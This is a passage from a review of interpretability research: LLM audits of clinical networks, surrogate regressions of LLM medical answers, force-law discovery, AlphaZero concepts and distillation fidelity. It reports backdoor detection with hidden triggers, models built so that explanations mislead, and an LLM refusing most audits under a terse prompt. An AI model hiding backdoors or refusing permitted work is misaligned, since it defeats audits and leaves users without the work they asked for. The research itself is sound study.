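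The planted flaws were large. The only one Astra missed was the smallest reversal, so it would probably detect a smaller share of subtler flaws. Every subgroup with a planted flaw contained at least 6% of the patients, and a flaw that affects only one exact blood pressure would be much harder to find by querying.

The prompt also defined the three kinds of problem that Astra should report, the same three that Liu and Yang had planted. They acknowledge that the study doesn't show what Astra would find without being told what to look for. This is the most important gap, because a script does at least as well when the kind of flaw is known in advance.

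All the models came from one trial, whose data have been public for years, so Astra may have read analyses of it. Those could have helped it guess the relationships but not the randomly drawn flaws. Another limit is that the researchers added the flaws to finished models, whereas real flaws usually come from bad training data. In their earlier study, they tested one such flaw by training a network on simulated records that left out many deaths of women farmers over 65. Using a calculation tool, Astra identified this group almost exactly in all six audits and raised one false alarm in six audits of an unbiased network.

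### Reading weights or sending queries

That earlier study mainly tested whether an auditor needs a network's weights. Liu and Yang trained networks with 105 to 38,401 weights, some on data with one planted relationship, such as a risk that rises only when two laboratory values are both high. Astra, given the weights in the prompt and no tools, recovered the relationship in all 12 attempts on networks with 353 weights. It recovered the interaction between the two laboratory values in only one of three attempts when the networks had 3,457 weights.

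With a tool for calculations, it succeeded in all 39 attempts, including those on the largest networks. In 12 of them, the tool gave only the network's predictions, and Liu and Yang found no measurable loss from hiding the weights. The stroke study had the same result on a smaller scale, with Astra's formulas for the two clean neural networks scoring 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without.

The wording of the instructions mattered more. In the earlier study, Astra was given the one-sentence instruction "Answer the user's request" and declined 17 of 21 audits and repairs, usually saying that the task had no unique answer. After Liu and Yang added a paragraph telling it to make reasonable choices and continue, it declined none of 24. A researcher who had tried only the first instruction might have concluded that Astra couldn't audit networks.

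These experiments are part of a dispute that began in November 2026, when Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that Astra can read raw weights and could, for example, tell which video game a small network had learned to play. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues repeated the test in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026). Astra named the right game in all 12 attempts but did no better than chance when they shuffled the weights, so its answers depended on how the weights were arranged. But each weight in the first layer corresponds to one square of the board, so a person can also see where the paddle or the maze is from a simple plot of these weights.

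Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on three games of their own. Astra recovered the board layouts but missed most of the rules. In a whack-a-mole game, it found the nine holes but concluded that the player collects moles by stepping on them.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested Claude Opus 5.5 on image classifiers with about 125,000 weights. Claude recognised networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photos in ten classes, and noticed that the output weights separated vehicles from animals. Ahmed then renumbered the outputs. Claude found the vehicle group in its new position but still named the classes in their usual order, and all nine of its interpretations of class pairs were wrong. It also mistook a satellite-image classifier for one trained on animal photos, and labelled the output for trees "frog". Most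 of these results come from single runs, and nobody could trace 125,000 weights by hand in one reply. The results show that Claude filled gaps with familiar data sets, but they don't show that it would fail if it had a calculator.

Special training helps language models read weights, at least on tiny networks. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to read the weights of transformers with about 2,000 parameters. It predicted their outputs with 99% accuracy, but only when ordinary code carried out the steps between the individual weight calculations. A second version looked for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular input triggers. When set to catch 94% of the networks with one common type of backdoor, it also flagged 20% of clean networks.

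Backdoors are the best reason to want the weights, because a query reveals a backdoor only if it contains the trigger. *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2026) compares reading the weights with querying the network, using networks with 433 parameters that screen requests for radiotherapy plans. From the weights alone, Claude Opus 5.5 identified all 15 flaws that disabled or shifted a rule, but only one of three hidden triggers. With at most 150 queries and no weights, it found the disabled or shifted rule in all five such networks it was given, in less time, and also found one of the three triggers. Reading the weights was also a poor way to confirm that a network was sound, since Claude cleared only two of five healthy networks when it was not forced to give a verdict.

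On this evidence, an auditor who can run calculations and send enough queries can describe how a small model treats ordinary inputs without access to its weights, but needs the weights to repair the model by editing it. Claude fixed all 16 flaws it had found in the radiotherapy networks, changing a median of three parameters, although several of the repairs failed when the network ran at lower numerical precision.

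### A regression fitted to a language model's answers

A language model can also be the black box. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, asked three language models for medical predictions and fitted a regression to the answers. Their first experiment, on the risk of heart disease and stroke, had three steps:

1. They chose 20 known risk factors and generated 20,000 imaginary patients, drawing each factor at random from a wide range.
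2. They described each patient in sentences and asked GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the patient's ten-year risk, ten times each.
3. They fitted a linear regression for each language model, with its answers as the outcome and the risk factors as inputs.

Each coefficient then shows how strongly a language model's answers depend on one factor. The researchers wrote every fact in the prompt, so missing inputs cannot distort the coefficients as they can with the COMPAS file. They also drew the factors separately, so one factor cannot stand in for another.

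The clearest result is that GPT-4 and Claude raised their estimates of kidney function for black patients. Doctors use a patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product in the blood, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. A widely used equation from 2009 multiplied the result by 1.159 for black patients, an adjustment that medical societies have since rejected. Han and colleagues included race as an input and fitted an equation of the same form to each language model's estimates. The multiplier for black patients was 1.153 for GPT-4, 1.227 for Claude and 1.008 for Gemini. If GPT-4 gave a white patient an estimate of 52, it would typically give an otherwise identical black patient about 60. An estimate that is too high can delay the diagnosis of kidney disease.

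The heart-disease experiment also suggested medical errors, but the evidence is weaker. A high waist-to-hip ratio is an established risk factor. Its coefficient was nine times larger for Claude than for GPT-4, and slightly negative for Gemini, though not distinguishable from zero. Gemini also associated higher uric acid with lower risk, contrary to the known association. This effect was small, and the regression used ten answers per patient, which are probably very similar. If they were identical and the analysis treated them as independent, the correct confidence interval would be about three times wider and would include zero. The kidney experiment doesn't have this problem because it used one answer per patient.

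Han and colleagues tested their heart-disease formulas on 357,113 people in the UK Biobank, a large health study. The formulas ranked people by risk slightly better than two standard clinical calculators did. The researchers argue that poor predictions would have meant the formulas failed to approximate the language model. But this confuses accuracy with fidelity to the model. If the model were wrong about heart disease, formulas that described it correctly should also predict badly.

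They also count the formulas' smooth predictions as an advantage over the language models' answers, which cluster around certain values. Smooth predictions are useful in a risk calculator, but they mean the formulas fail to reproduce this part of the language models' behaviour.

The race multiplier is easy to check without a formula by submitting the same imaginary patient twice, changing only the race. Such pairs would also show whether the gap is the same for healthy and failing kidneys, which a single multiplier cannot. The three language models date from 2023 and 2024, so their coefficients are weak evidence about current models, but anyone can submit the same imaginary patients to a newer one.

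## Physical formulas and chess concepts taken from trained networks

Han and colleagues chose the shape of each formula before fitting it to language models' answers. Such a formula can measure how much each input matters, but it can't reveal a kind of relationship that nobody thought to include. Scientists hope to get more from a trained network, such as a new law or an idea they can use without the network. Physics is a good place to test this hope because physicists already know many of the right laws. Chess is another because researchers can use new positions to test whether experts have learned something.

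### Searching for a formula

Symbolic regression searches for the shape of a formula as well as its numbers. The investigator chooses the building blocks, such as addition, multiplication and sine. A program combines them into candidate formulas, keeps the better ones and varies them. A long enough formula can fit any data, so the program has to trade error against length, for example by minimising

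score = error + penalty × length

Suppose noisy measurements of a force at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give 1.01, 0.24, 0.12 and 0.06. The table uses a penalty of 0.01 and counts every number, variable and operation as one symbol.

| Formula | Length | Typical error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 1 | 0.382 | 0.392 |
| 1/r | 3 | 0.193 | 0.223 |
| 1/(r × r) | 5 | 0.008 | 0.058 |
| a + r × (b + r × (c + r × d)) | 13 | 0 | 0.130 |

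With the right values of a, b, c and d, the longest formula passes through all four points. But at a distance of 5 it gives −0.53, which would mean that the two bodies repel each other. The inverse-square formula gives 0.04 there and has the best score. The choice depends on the penalty, though, since the longest formula scores best with no penalty and the constant scores best with a penalty of 0.1.

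A formula fitted to a network's outputs is a surrogate for the network, so it can describe the network accurately and still be wrong about the world. This was true of most of the unexpected relationships that Astra found in the stroke models.

### Force laws from graph networks

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, made the search for formulas easier by using a network that can be divided into small parts. A graph network represents each particle as a node and each possible interaction as an edge between two nodes. One learned function, the edge function, takes the properties of a pair of particles and computes a message. Another takes a particle's properties and the sum of its messages, and predicts how the particle will move. After training, the researchers fitted a short formula to each function separately,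 then replaced the functions in the model with the formulas.

This division makes the search much smaller. If ten bodies each have a mass and three coordinates, a formula for the whole system has 40 possible inputs, while a formula for the edge function has eight. The same edge function is used for every pair of bodies, so its formula also applies to systems with more or fewer bodies.

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, applied this approach to the real solar system. They trained a graph network on 30 years of trajectories of the Sun, the planets and the large moons, with the edge function in the role of the force between two bodies. Symbolic regression on that function gave a law equivalent to Newton's law of gravitation:

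F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between the bodies and G is a constant. The researchers also recovered the masses from the trajectories.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, point out that Lemos and colleagues built Newton's laws of motion into the network's architecture. These laws relate a body's acceleration to its mass and the total force on it, but they don't specify how gravity depends on mass and distance, so the network had to learn only that.

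The built-in laws also make the edge function easier to interpret. In a network without them, the edge function could return twice the force and the next function could halve it without changing the predictions. Fixing how force turns into acceleration removes much of this freedom.

The result from Lemos and colleagues is evidence that their method works when researchers know how to divide up the problem. They also see it as evidence that the method can discover unknown laws, but researchers studying an unfamiliar system may not know which parts to separate, and finding out could be most of the work.

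### A transformer that predicts orbits

Vafa and colleagues asked whether a transformer without this structure would learn Newton's law by predicting orbits. They simulated solar systems with one to ten planets and recorded the positions every week or six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million sequences to predict the next bin, much as a language model predicts the next word.

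The transformer's predictions had an R-squared above 0.9999 on solar systems it had not seen. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousand times smaller than that of a baseline that assumed the planet did not move.

The researchers then fine-tuned the transformer to output forces instead of positions. In one test, they supplied the correct forces for 1% of the points on the orbits of our solar system, and the transformer predicted the rest poorly. In another, they fine-tuned it on 9,000 simulated systems and ran a symbolic regression program, PySR, on its predictions of the force's strength for five samples of 1,000 points. They call each sample a galaxy.

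| Sample | Formula found (up to a constant factor) |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

In these formulas, m₁ is the planet's mass and m₂ the star's. None resembles Newton's law, and three don't contain the distance at all.

For comparison, Vafa and colleagues built an oracle, a simple procedure with access to the true masses, positions and velocities. It predicts the force from the two most similar cases with known forces. The formula search program PySR recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples. PySR could therefore find the law when the predictions followed it, which suggests that the transformer's predictions did not.

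Vafa and colleagues go further and conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but their procedure doesn't support this. A single fine-tuned transformer made all the predictions, and each sample was a random draw from the same test set, so the five formulas describe the same function. They are better read as the results of failed searches than as different laws. When no short formula fits well, many fit almost equally badly, and chance can decide which one the search returns, just as it can decide the splits in an unstable decision tree. The formula for sample 2 is practically a constant. Its value varies by less than one part in 100,000, because the simulated planets have masses of at most 0.001 in the simulation's units.

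The researchers also tested three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without fine-tuning. For each of five solar systems, the models received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The prompt did not label the numbers as forces. Most results were poor, although the task has a short solution. In the paper's example prompt, multiplying each given force by the squared distance from the Sun always gives about 0.0212. These models date from 2025, so their poor results are weak evidence about current models.

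### Does the transformer lack the law?

The failure may be partly due to missing information, because the force on a simulated planet can't be worked out from its path alone. The gravitational force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but the acceleration is the force divided by that mass, so the mass cancels out. A heavy planet and a light one that start in the same place at the same speed follow almost the same path. The simulated planets' masses differed by a factor of up to 10,000, and the simulation left out the planets' pull on each other, which might have revealed their masses.

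Vafa and colleagues partly compensated for this by including two correct forces from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. But to use them, the transformer had to match them to the right orbit, whereas the oracle received the masses directly. The comparison therefore doesn't fully show whether the transformer lacked the law or the masses.

Missing masses can't explain all the results. In the test on our own solar system, the researchers rescaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit was 1, which removes the effect of the planet's mass, and the predictions were still poor. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. Symbolic regression on its predictions gave m₁/exp(r), which is wrong but does rise with mass and fall with distance.

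In their main test, which they call an inductive bias probe, they fine-tuned 100 copies of the transformer, each on 100 examples of a different simple function of the planets' true positions, velocities and masses, rather than on forces. If the transformer had learned to represent these quantities, each copy should give similar answers for orbits where the quantities are similar. But it often gave different answers for such orbits, and similar answers for very different ones.

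For the board game Othello, however, the same probe rated a transformer trained on the moves of 20 million games no higher than an untrained one. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the two scored about the same at treating identical boards alike (0.70 trained, 0.71 untrained), and the trained one scored worse at telling different boards apart (0.62 against 0.84). Yet after both were fine-tuned to judge which player had more pieces, the trained transformer was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%. Training on moves had taught the transformer something useful about the board that the probe didn't detect. Vafa and colleagues report that higher probe scores generally went with better results on such tasks, but this pair is an exception.

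When Othello models were fine-tuned to reconstruct the board, their incorrect boards often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the correct ones. This suggests that the models had learned only enough about the board to tell which moves are legal, which is all they need to predict those moves.

### Reading the activations instead

A different objection is that fine-tuning changes the model under study. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment without changing the transformer's weights. They used a linear probe, a weighted sum of the transformer's activations, and fitted it to match the known force. They then tested the probe on 50 sets of orbits outside the range of the training data.

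| Method | Correlation with true force | Average percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the model's inputs | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Linear probe on the unchanged model's activations | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Fine-tuning only the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 0.05 | 81.5% |

Internò and colleagues conclude that the transformer had encoded the force and that fine-tuning destroyed the encoding. After fine-tuning, the neurons that had changed most tracked speed and distance less closely, but still tracked mass. They blame the fine-tuning data, in which every star had a mass of 1. This may explain the test on our own solar system, which has only one star, but not the five strange formulas, because the stars' masses in that test ranged from 0.5 to 5.

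Fine-tuning can also make it look as if the original model had learned a quantity when it hadn't. Internò and colleagues trained models to predict a simulated supernova, and all of them did badly. Linear probes for the gas's internal energy reached correlations below about 0.2. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, apparently because the model learned the quantity during fine-tuning. Results after fine-tuning are therefore weak evidence of whether the original model had learned the quantity.

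Linear probes can show that a quantity is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it to predict orbits, as Vafa and colleagues had already pointed out. Internò and colleagues also ran symbolic regression on their probe's outputs. The resulting formula, which they describe as an approximation, contains the correct 1/r² term but adds an expression in distance and star mass to it, whereas Newton's law multiplies 1/r² by the masses.

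### Ellipses instead of forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) try to explain why the transformer failed to learn Newton's law. They first blame the 7,000 bins. Each bin starts out as a random vector, so the transformer has to learn from data which bins are next to each other. When they fitted a linear probe to the bin vectors in the released model, it recovered the coordinates with an R-squared of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. They argue that a model that represents positions this poorly can't compute distances, let alone forces.

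This explanation is incomplete. The transformer predicted positions far more precisely than an R-squared of 0.86 would allow, so its later layers must recover the positions more accurately. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the map might exist in a nonlinear form.

Their more important finding comes from transformers that they trained themselves on a simpler problem, with one planet and a fixed star. These models received coordinates as ordinary numbers, with some noise added during training so that small errors would not build up. The researchers then varied how many past positions a model could use. Under Newton's laws, two are enough if the time step Δt is short:

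next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

Under Newton's law of gravitation, a planet's acceleration depends only on its current position. In Kepler's older description, a planet moves along an ellipse, so an observer can fit an ellipse to many past positions and continue the curve. Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for both the force and the shape of the ellipse.

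| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Models given more past positions also predicted orbits more accurately, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training a model to predict orbits therefore doesn't necessarily lead it to learn Newton's law. Liu and colleagues found the force only by withholding past positions that would have improved the predictions.

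These results also weaken the case that Internò and colleagues make. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R-squared of at most 0.83, and the models that tracked ellipses almost perfectly reached about 0.9 for the force, so a linear probe can find something close to the force in a model that mainly represents ellipses. The figures are only roughly comparable because the experiments used different models and test orbits. The probe's success is still not proof that the original transformer learned Newton's law, and Kepler's geometry is at least as plausible an explanation.

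Each of these tests started from a law or quantity that physicists already knew. Liu and colleagues list this as a limitation, because a linear probe requires the investigator to know what to look for. Learning something new from a network requires a method that generates ideas nobody has named yet.

### Finding a concept in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, mastered chess by playing against itself, without learning from human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for ideas that human players lack. A later version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025.

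The researchers represent a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activations. If z is the list of activations for a position and v is a list of weights of the same length, then

concept score = v₁ × z₁ + v₂ × z₂ + …

They find v by comparing the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines that it searched and rejected. The concept score must be higher along the chosen line. Suppose there are only two activations, with values of 3 and 1 on the chosen line and 1 and 2 on a rejected one. The weights (1, 0) qualify because they give the chosen line a score of 3 and the rejected line a score of 1, whereas (0, 1) give scores of 1 and 2. Among the directions that qualify, they look for one whose nonzero weights are few and small. This is a convex optimisation problem, which computers can solve reliably. Positions with high concept scores then serve as examples of the concept.

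Many directions found this way are useless to a chess player, so Schut and colleagues apply two filters. The novelty filter finds the main directions in which AlphaZero's activations vary, separately for its own games and for human games. It keeps a concept if the directions from AlphaZero's games reconstruct it better than those from human games.

The teachability filter uses as a student an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chooses the right moves in the concept's example positions. The researchers train the student on AlphaZero's choices in some of these positions and test it on others. If it improves on the test positions, the examples contain something it can learn and apply elsewhere.

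Neither filter shows that a concept is both new to people and learnable by them. A plan that players already know can still be rare in human games because they seldom get the chance to use it. The student network has much more in common with AlphaZero than a person does, so only a test with people can settle whether they can learn the concept.

### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues recruited four chess players with the title of grandmaster, the game's highest. Each player first attempted puzzles based on the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The table gives the results from the 2023 version.

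| Player | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, and they can't have done so by memorising solutions, because the final puzzles were new. But there were few players and few puzzles. The percentages fit tests of 12 puzzles for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, which would mean the players solved five, three, two and one more puzzles than before. If studying had no effect and each player was equally likely to do better or worse, all four would still improve one time in 16.

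The study describes no control group, which matters more than the small sample. The players may have improved because the final puzzles were easier, or because they had got used to an unfamiliar test. They may also have picked up AlphaZero's general style, such as its willingness to give up material, without learning the concepts. A control group could study AlphaZero's solutions to positions chosen without regard to the concepts, then take the same final test. If the players who had studied the concepts improved more, the concepts would be the likely reason.

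The scoring counts AlphaZero's move as the right answer, so a higher score means that a player agrees with AlphaZero more often, which is a form of fidelity. AlphaZero plays better than any person, so its move is usually good, but it may only work if the player also finds the right continuation many moves later. A grandmaster who copies the move without seeing that continuation could end up in a worse position than if she had played her own.

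## Models that score alike but have learned different things

The AlphaZero study scored grandmasters by how often they chose the program's moves. Researchers usually compare two models similarly, by counting how often they give the same answers on a test set. But this count can miss many differences between the models. Two models can be equally accurate and still disagree on many cases, and they can agree on almost every familiar case but diverge on new kinds of input.

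### Students that don't match their teachers

Distillation should produce a close match, because the student trains directly on the teacher's outputs. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) tested this with students that had the same architecture as their teachers, so a student could match its teacher perfectly by learning the same weights. The students trained only on the teacher's output probabilities, never the true labels, and the researchers measured how often student and teacher gave the same top answer on test cases.

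Distillation worked as expected on an easy task, reading handwritten digits. A small teacher network labelled several hundred thousand images for its student, and the two then agreed on over 99% of test digits. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photos in 100 classes, students agreed with their teachers on only about 77% of test images. The table gives results for film reviews, which the models sorted into positive and negative, and for ImageNet, a large photo collection. Some teachers were ensembles, which average the outputs of several networks.

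| Data | Networks in the teacher | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 1 | 79.4% | 80.4% | 86.5% |
| Film reviews | 5 | 82.2% | 81.2% | 90.8% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 74.8% | 75.3% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 76.7% | 75.6% | 88.4% |

The single ImageNet teacher and its student differ in accuracy by half a point, so they could have agreed on up to 99.5% of the images, but they disagreed on one in seven. For the film reviews, the same calculation as for Trepan's trees shows that the single teacher and its student were both wrong on (20.6 + 19.6 − 13.5) / 2, or about 13.4% of reviews. The student therefore repeated about two thirds of its teacher's mistakes.

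Even the remaining agreement may not come from imitation. Two accurate models agree on many cases because both are right. To measure this effect, Stanton and colleagues trained a second student on a different teacher and compared it with the first teacher. The second student often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well as that teacher's own student did. The same comparison is a good baseline for any surrogate. If a tree extracted from one bank's model agrees equally well with another bank's model, the tree probably describes what the two models have in common rather than how either works.

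### Why distillation stops short

Stanton and colleagues ruled out several explanations for why students disagree with their teachers. A student with the same architecture as its teacher has enough capacity to match it by definition, and doubling the depth of students that learned from ensembles raised agreement by only two or three points. A different type of network gave similar results. More training images helped a little. They also tried many ways of varying the images, and the best raised agreement with a five-network teacher to 86%.

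They concluded that the main obstacle is optimisation, meaning that training doesn't find the weights that would match the teacher. For a small network with the same architecture as its teacher, agreement on the training images themselves was only 79.0% after the usual 300 passes through the data and 83.3% after 5,000. The researchers then started the student partway between random weights and the teacher's final weights:

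starting weights = λ × teacher's weights + (1 − λ) × random weights

With λ at 0.25 or below, the student still disagreed with its teacher on many images after training. At 0.375, agreement rose to nearly 100%. A perfect solution therefore exists and training can reach it, but only if the student starts nearby. An investigator who has only a black box's outputs has no way to start a student there.

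Optimisation can't be the whole explanation. Larger students trained on images with only basic variation matched their teachers almost perfectly on the training data but still disagreed with them on test images. They needed more examples to determine the teacher's behaviour. But when Stanton and colleagues added 50,000 synthetic images, agreement on the training data fell to 95%, and with heavily distorted images it fell to about 60%. They describe this as a trade-off, because extra examples give more information about the teacher but are harder to match.

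A student model sometimes benefited from failing to match its teacher. When it learned from a single network of its own kind, it could be more accurate than that network, but this advantage shrank as more data brought the two into closer agreement. Zhou made the same point about rules extracted from a network, which can be more accurate than the network only if they disagree with it.

Later studies also found that a student's accuracy and its agreement with its teacher can vary independently. In *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness* (2026), the gain in accuracy depended on the student's size, but agreement was about the same for every pair of networks. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak relation between a language model's agreement with its teacher and its performance, and a negative one on two sets of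 arithmetic problems. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), which used students with their teachers' architecture and focused on small data sets, found a stronger relation. Students that matched their teachers more closely tended to show larger gains, though agreement always stayed below 100%.

### Simplified transformers on new kinds of input

Stanton and colleagues could see the mismatch because it appeared on ordinary test data. A mismatch is harder to notice when the surrogate matches the model on all the familiar cases. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues studied this problem with transformers trained on strings of nested brackets. The strings used 20 types of bracket, nested at most ten deep, and the transformers had to predict which type should close next.

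To do this, a transformer needs to find the most recent bracket that is still open, which it does through attention. At each position, the network computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with another list, called a key, at each earlier position. The better a key matches the query, the more information flows from that key's position. An attention head is a component that computes one such pattern of matches.

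Researchers often simplify the keys and queries before trying to interpret them. Friedman and colleagues put the simplified versions back into the transformer and ran it, so they could compare its predictions with the original's. They used three simplifications:

- **Fewer dimensions.** They found the main directions in which the keys and queries vary across 1,000 training strings and discarded the rest.
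- **Clusters.** They grouped similar keys and queries and replaced each with the centre of its group. This resembles the extraction of automata from recurrent networks, where many state vectors become one state.
- **One-hot attention.** They gave all the attention to the single best-matching position, instead of spreading it over several.

They then tested three kinds of string: those with the same arrangement of opening and closing brackets as a training string but different bracket types, those with new arrangements, and those with brackets nested more than ten levels deep. The original transformers were perfect on the familiar arrangements, almost perfect on the new ones, and about 75% accurate on the deeper strings.

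The transformer simplified to four dimensions matched the original's predictions on nearly 100% of familiar cases. On new arrangements, the original still did well, but the two often made different predictions. Someone who studied the four-dimensional version would have concluded that the original could handle only familiar arrangements. The eight-dimensional version failed on many brackets at depths 11 and 12 that the original predicted correctly.

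One-hot attention led to the opposite mistake, because an investigator who relied on it would have overestimated how well the transformer copes with depth. It matched the original well on both familiar and new arrangements, but was slightly more accurate than the original on the deeper strings. A simplification that passes one test on new inputs may therefore still fail another.

Friedman and colleagues suggest that the reduced keys and queries keep coarse information, such as whether a bracket is at an odd or even depth, and lose finer distinctions. Coarse information is often enough for familiar strings. They expect that fitting the simplification on more varied strings will help in some cases. But a method that keeps only the largest variations will discard a feature that varies little in the data, even if that feature matters on new inputs. The investigator also has to think of the new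 kinds of input in advance.

The effect also appeared in larger transformers that predicted the next character of computer code. The researchers trained them on Java and simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified transformers generally matched the originals better on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which the transformers had never seen. The gaps were largest when the transformer had to repeat a name used earlier in the code. Among the characters in such names that the original had predicted correctly, simplifying one head reduced the match to 75% for Java and to as little as 61% for another language. That head seems to be an induction head, the copying mechanism found in language models. There was no clear gap for Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

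### One set of training data, several rules

Models can diverge on new inputs even when nobody has simplified them. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. They chose the training strings so that two different rules would both classify every string correctly. One rule accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The other also requires proper nesting, so each closing bracket must come after its partner.

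| String | Equal numbers? | Properly nested? | Could appear in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | yes | yes | yes |
| `(()` | no | no | yes |
| `())(` | yes | no | no |
| `)(` | yes | no | no |

All 270 transformers reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. The researchers then tested them on strings like the last two in the table. Most fell into separate groups. One group accepted these strings because they had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and another rejected them because the nesting was wrong. A small third group accepted a string if it began with an opening bracket. They can't have been using that rule on familiar strings, because it gives the wrong answer for half of the strings they should reject. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early in training and suppressed only on familiar input.

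The number of layers, the training settings, and chance factors such as the random starting weights all influenced which rule a transformer followed. Similarly, a bank that trained its lending model twice on the same records could get two models that agree on every past applicant but disagree about a new kind of applicant.

Li and colleagues could often predict a transformer's rule from its internals, without showing it any new strings. They looked for attention heads that separate the positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones from the rest. Transformers with a head that did this on familiar strings usually followed the nesting rule on new ones. This held among two-layer transformers and among three-layer ones.

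Some of these heads helped transformers follow the nesting rule, but others interfered with it. The researchers made attention uniform, which removes the pattern while leaving the rest of the network intact. Transformers with one type of head then followed the rule less reliably on new strings, as expected if the heads carry it out. Transformers with the other type followed it more reliably, even though having that type was a good sign that a transformer followed the rule.

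Interventions on familiar strings would not have revealed this. Making attention uniform lowered accuracy on those strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings were weakly correlated (0.24). A component that seems unnecessary on the test set may therefore matter a great deal on other inputs.

This is encouraging evidence that a model's internals can help predict its behaviour on new input, but the setting was unusually favourable. Li and colleagues had hundreds of comparable transformers and knew the possible rules, so they could check which patterns went with which rule. Someone studying a single large language model has neither advantage.

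Many different attention patterns can solve the same task. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) reports transformers that reach at least 97% accuracy on a bracket task, but whose attention does not follow the readable pattern one would expect. The paper criticises methods that look at only one part of a network at a time. Developers can also deliberately build models so that explanations of them are misleading, for example by changing the attention weights without affecting the predictions.

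### The same answer from different sentences

Outsiders can't inspect the internals of a closed language model such as GPT-4o, so they may study an open one instead and hope that the findings carry over. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael et al., 2026) tested whether they do, using eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Its main test used yes/no questions, each with a short passage.

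Chlenski and colleagues first compared how strongly two models favoured "yes" over "no" on each question. They then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and compared how much each deletion changed the two models' answers. Across pairs of models, the median squared correlation was 0.718 for the answers and 0.451 for the effects of deletions. They conclude that models that give the same answer often do so for different reasons.

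The researchers also note that any two competent models will correlate highly because both lean towards "yes" on one set of questions and "no" on another, even if their confidence has little in common within each set. For one Llama model and GPT-4o, the squared correlation was 0.66 over all questions, but only 0.42 and 0.35 within the two sets. On questions that both models answered correctly, the gap between answers and deletions could reverse. The result supports the claim that agreement on answers overstates how similar two models are more strongly than it supports the claim that models usually reach the same answer for different reasons.

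The open models' attention patterns were very similar, with a median squared correlation of 0.90 when averaged over heads, but one model's attention explained less than 1% of the variation in how deletions typically affected another model's answers. All eleven models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

### ModelDiff: comparing two training recipes

Deleting sentences works when an investigator already knows which parts of the input to vary. In photographs, the relevant feature could be anything from a colour to an object in the background. *ModelDiff* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for finding such features without guessing them first. The method compares two training recipes, such as training with and without a particular step, by identifying which training images each recipe's models rely on.

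In one experiment, both recipes trained networks to recognise animals in the same photographs, but only one used data augmentation, which randomly flips and crops the images during training. The comparison has five steps.

**1. Estimate how each training image affects each prediction.** The researchers train many networks on random subsets of the photographs. For each test image, they then fit a linear regression that predicts how strongly a network will favour the correct class, based on which photographs were in its training set:

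predicted margin = w₁ × (1 if photo 1 was included, else 0) + w₂ × (1 if photo 2 was included, else 0) + …

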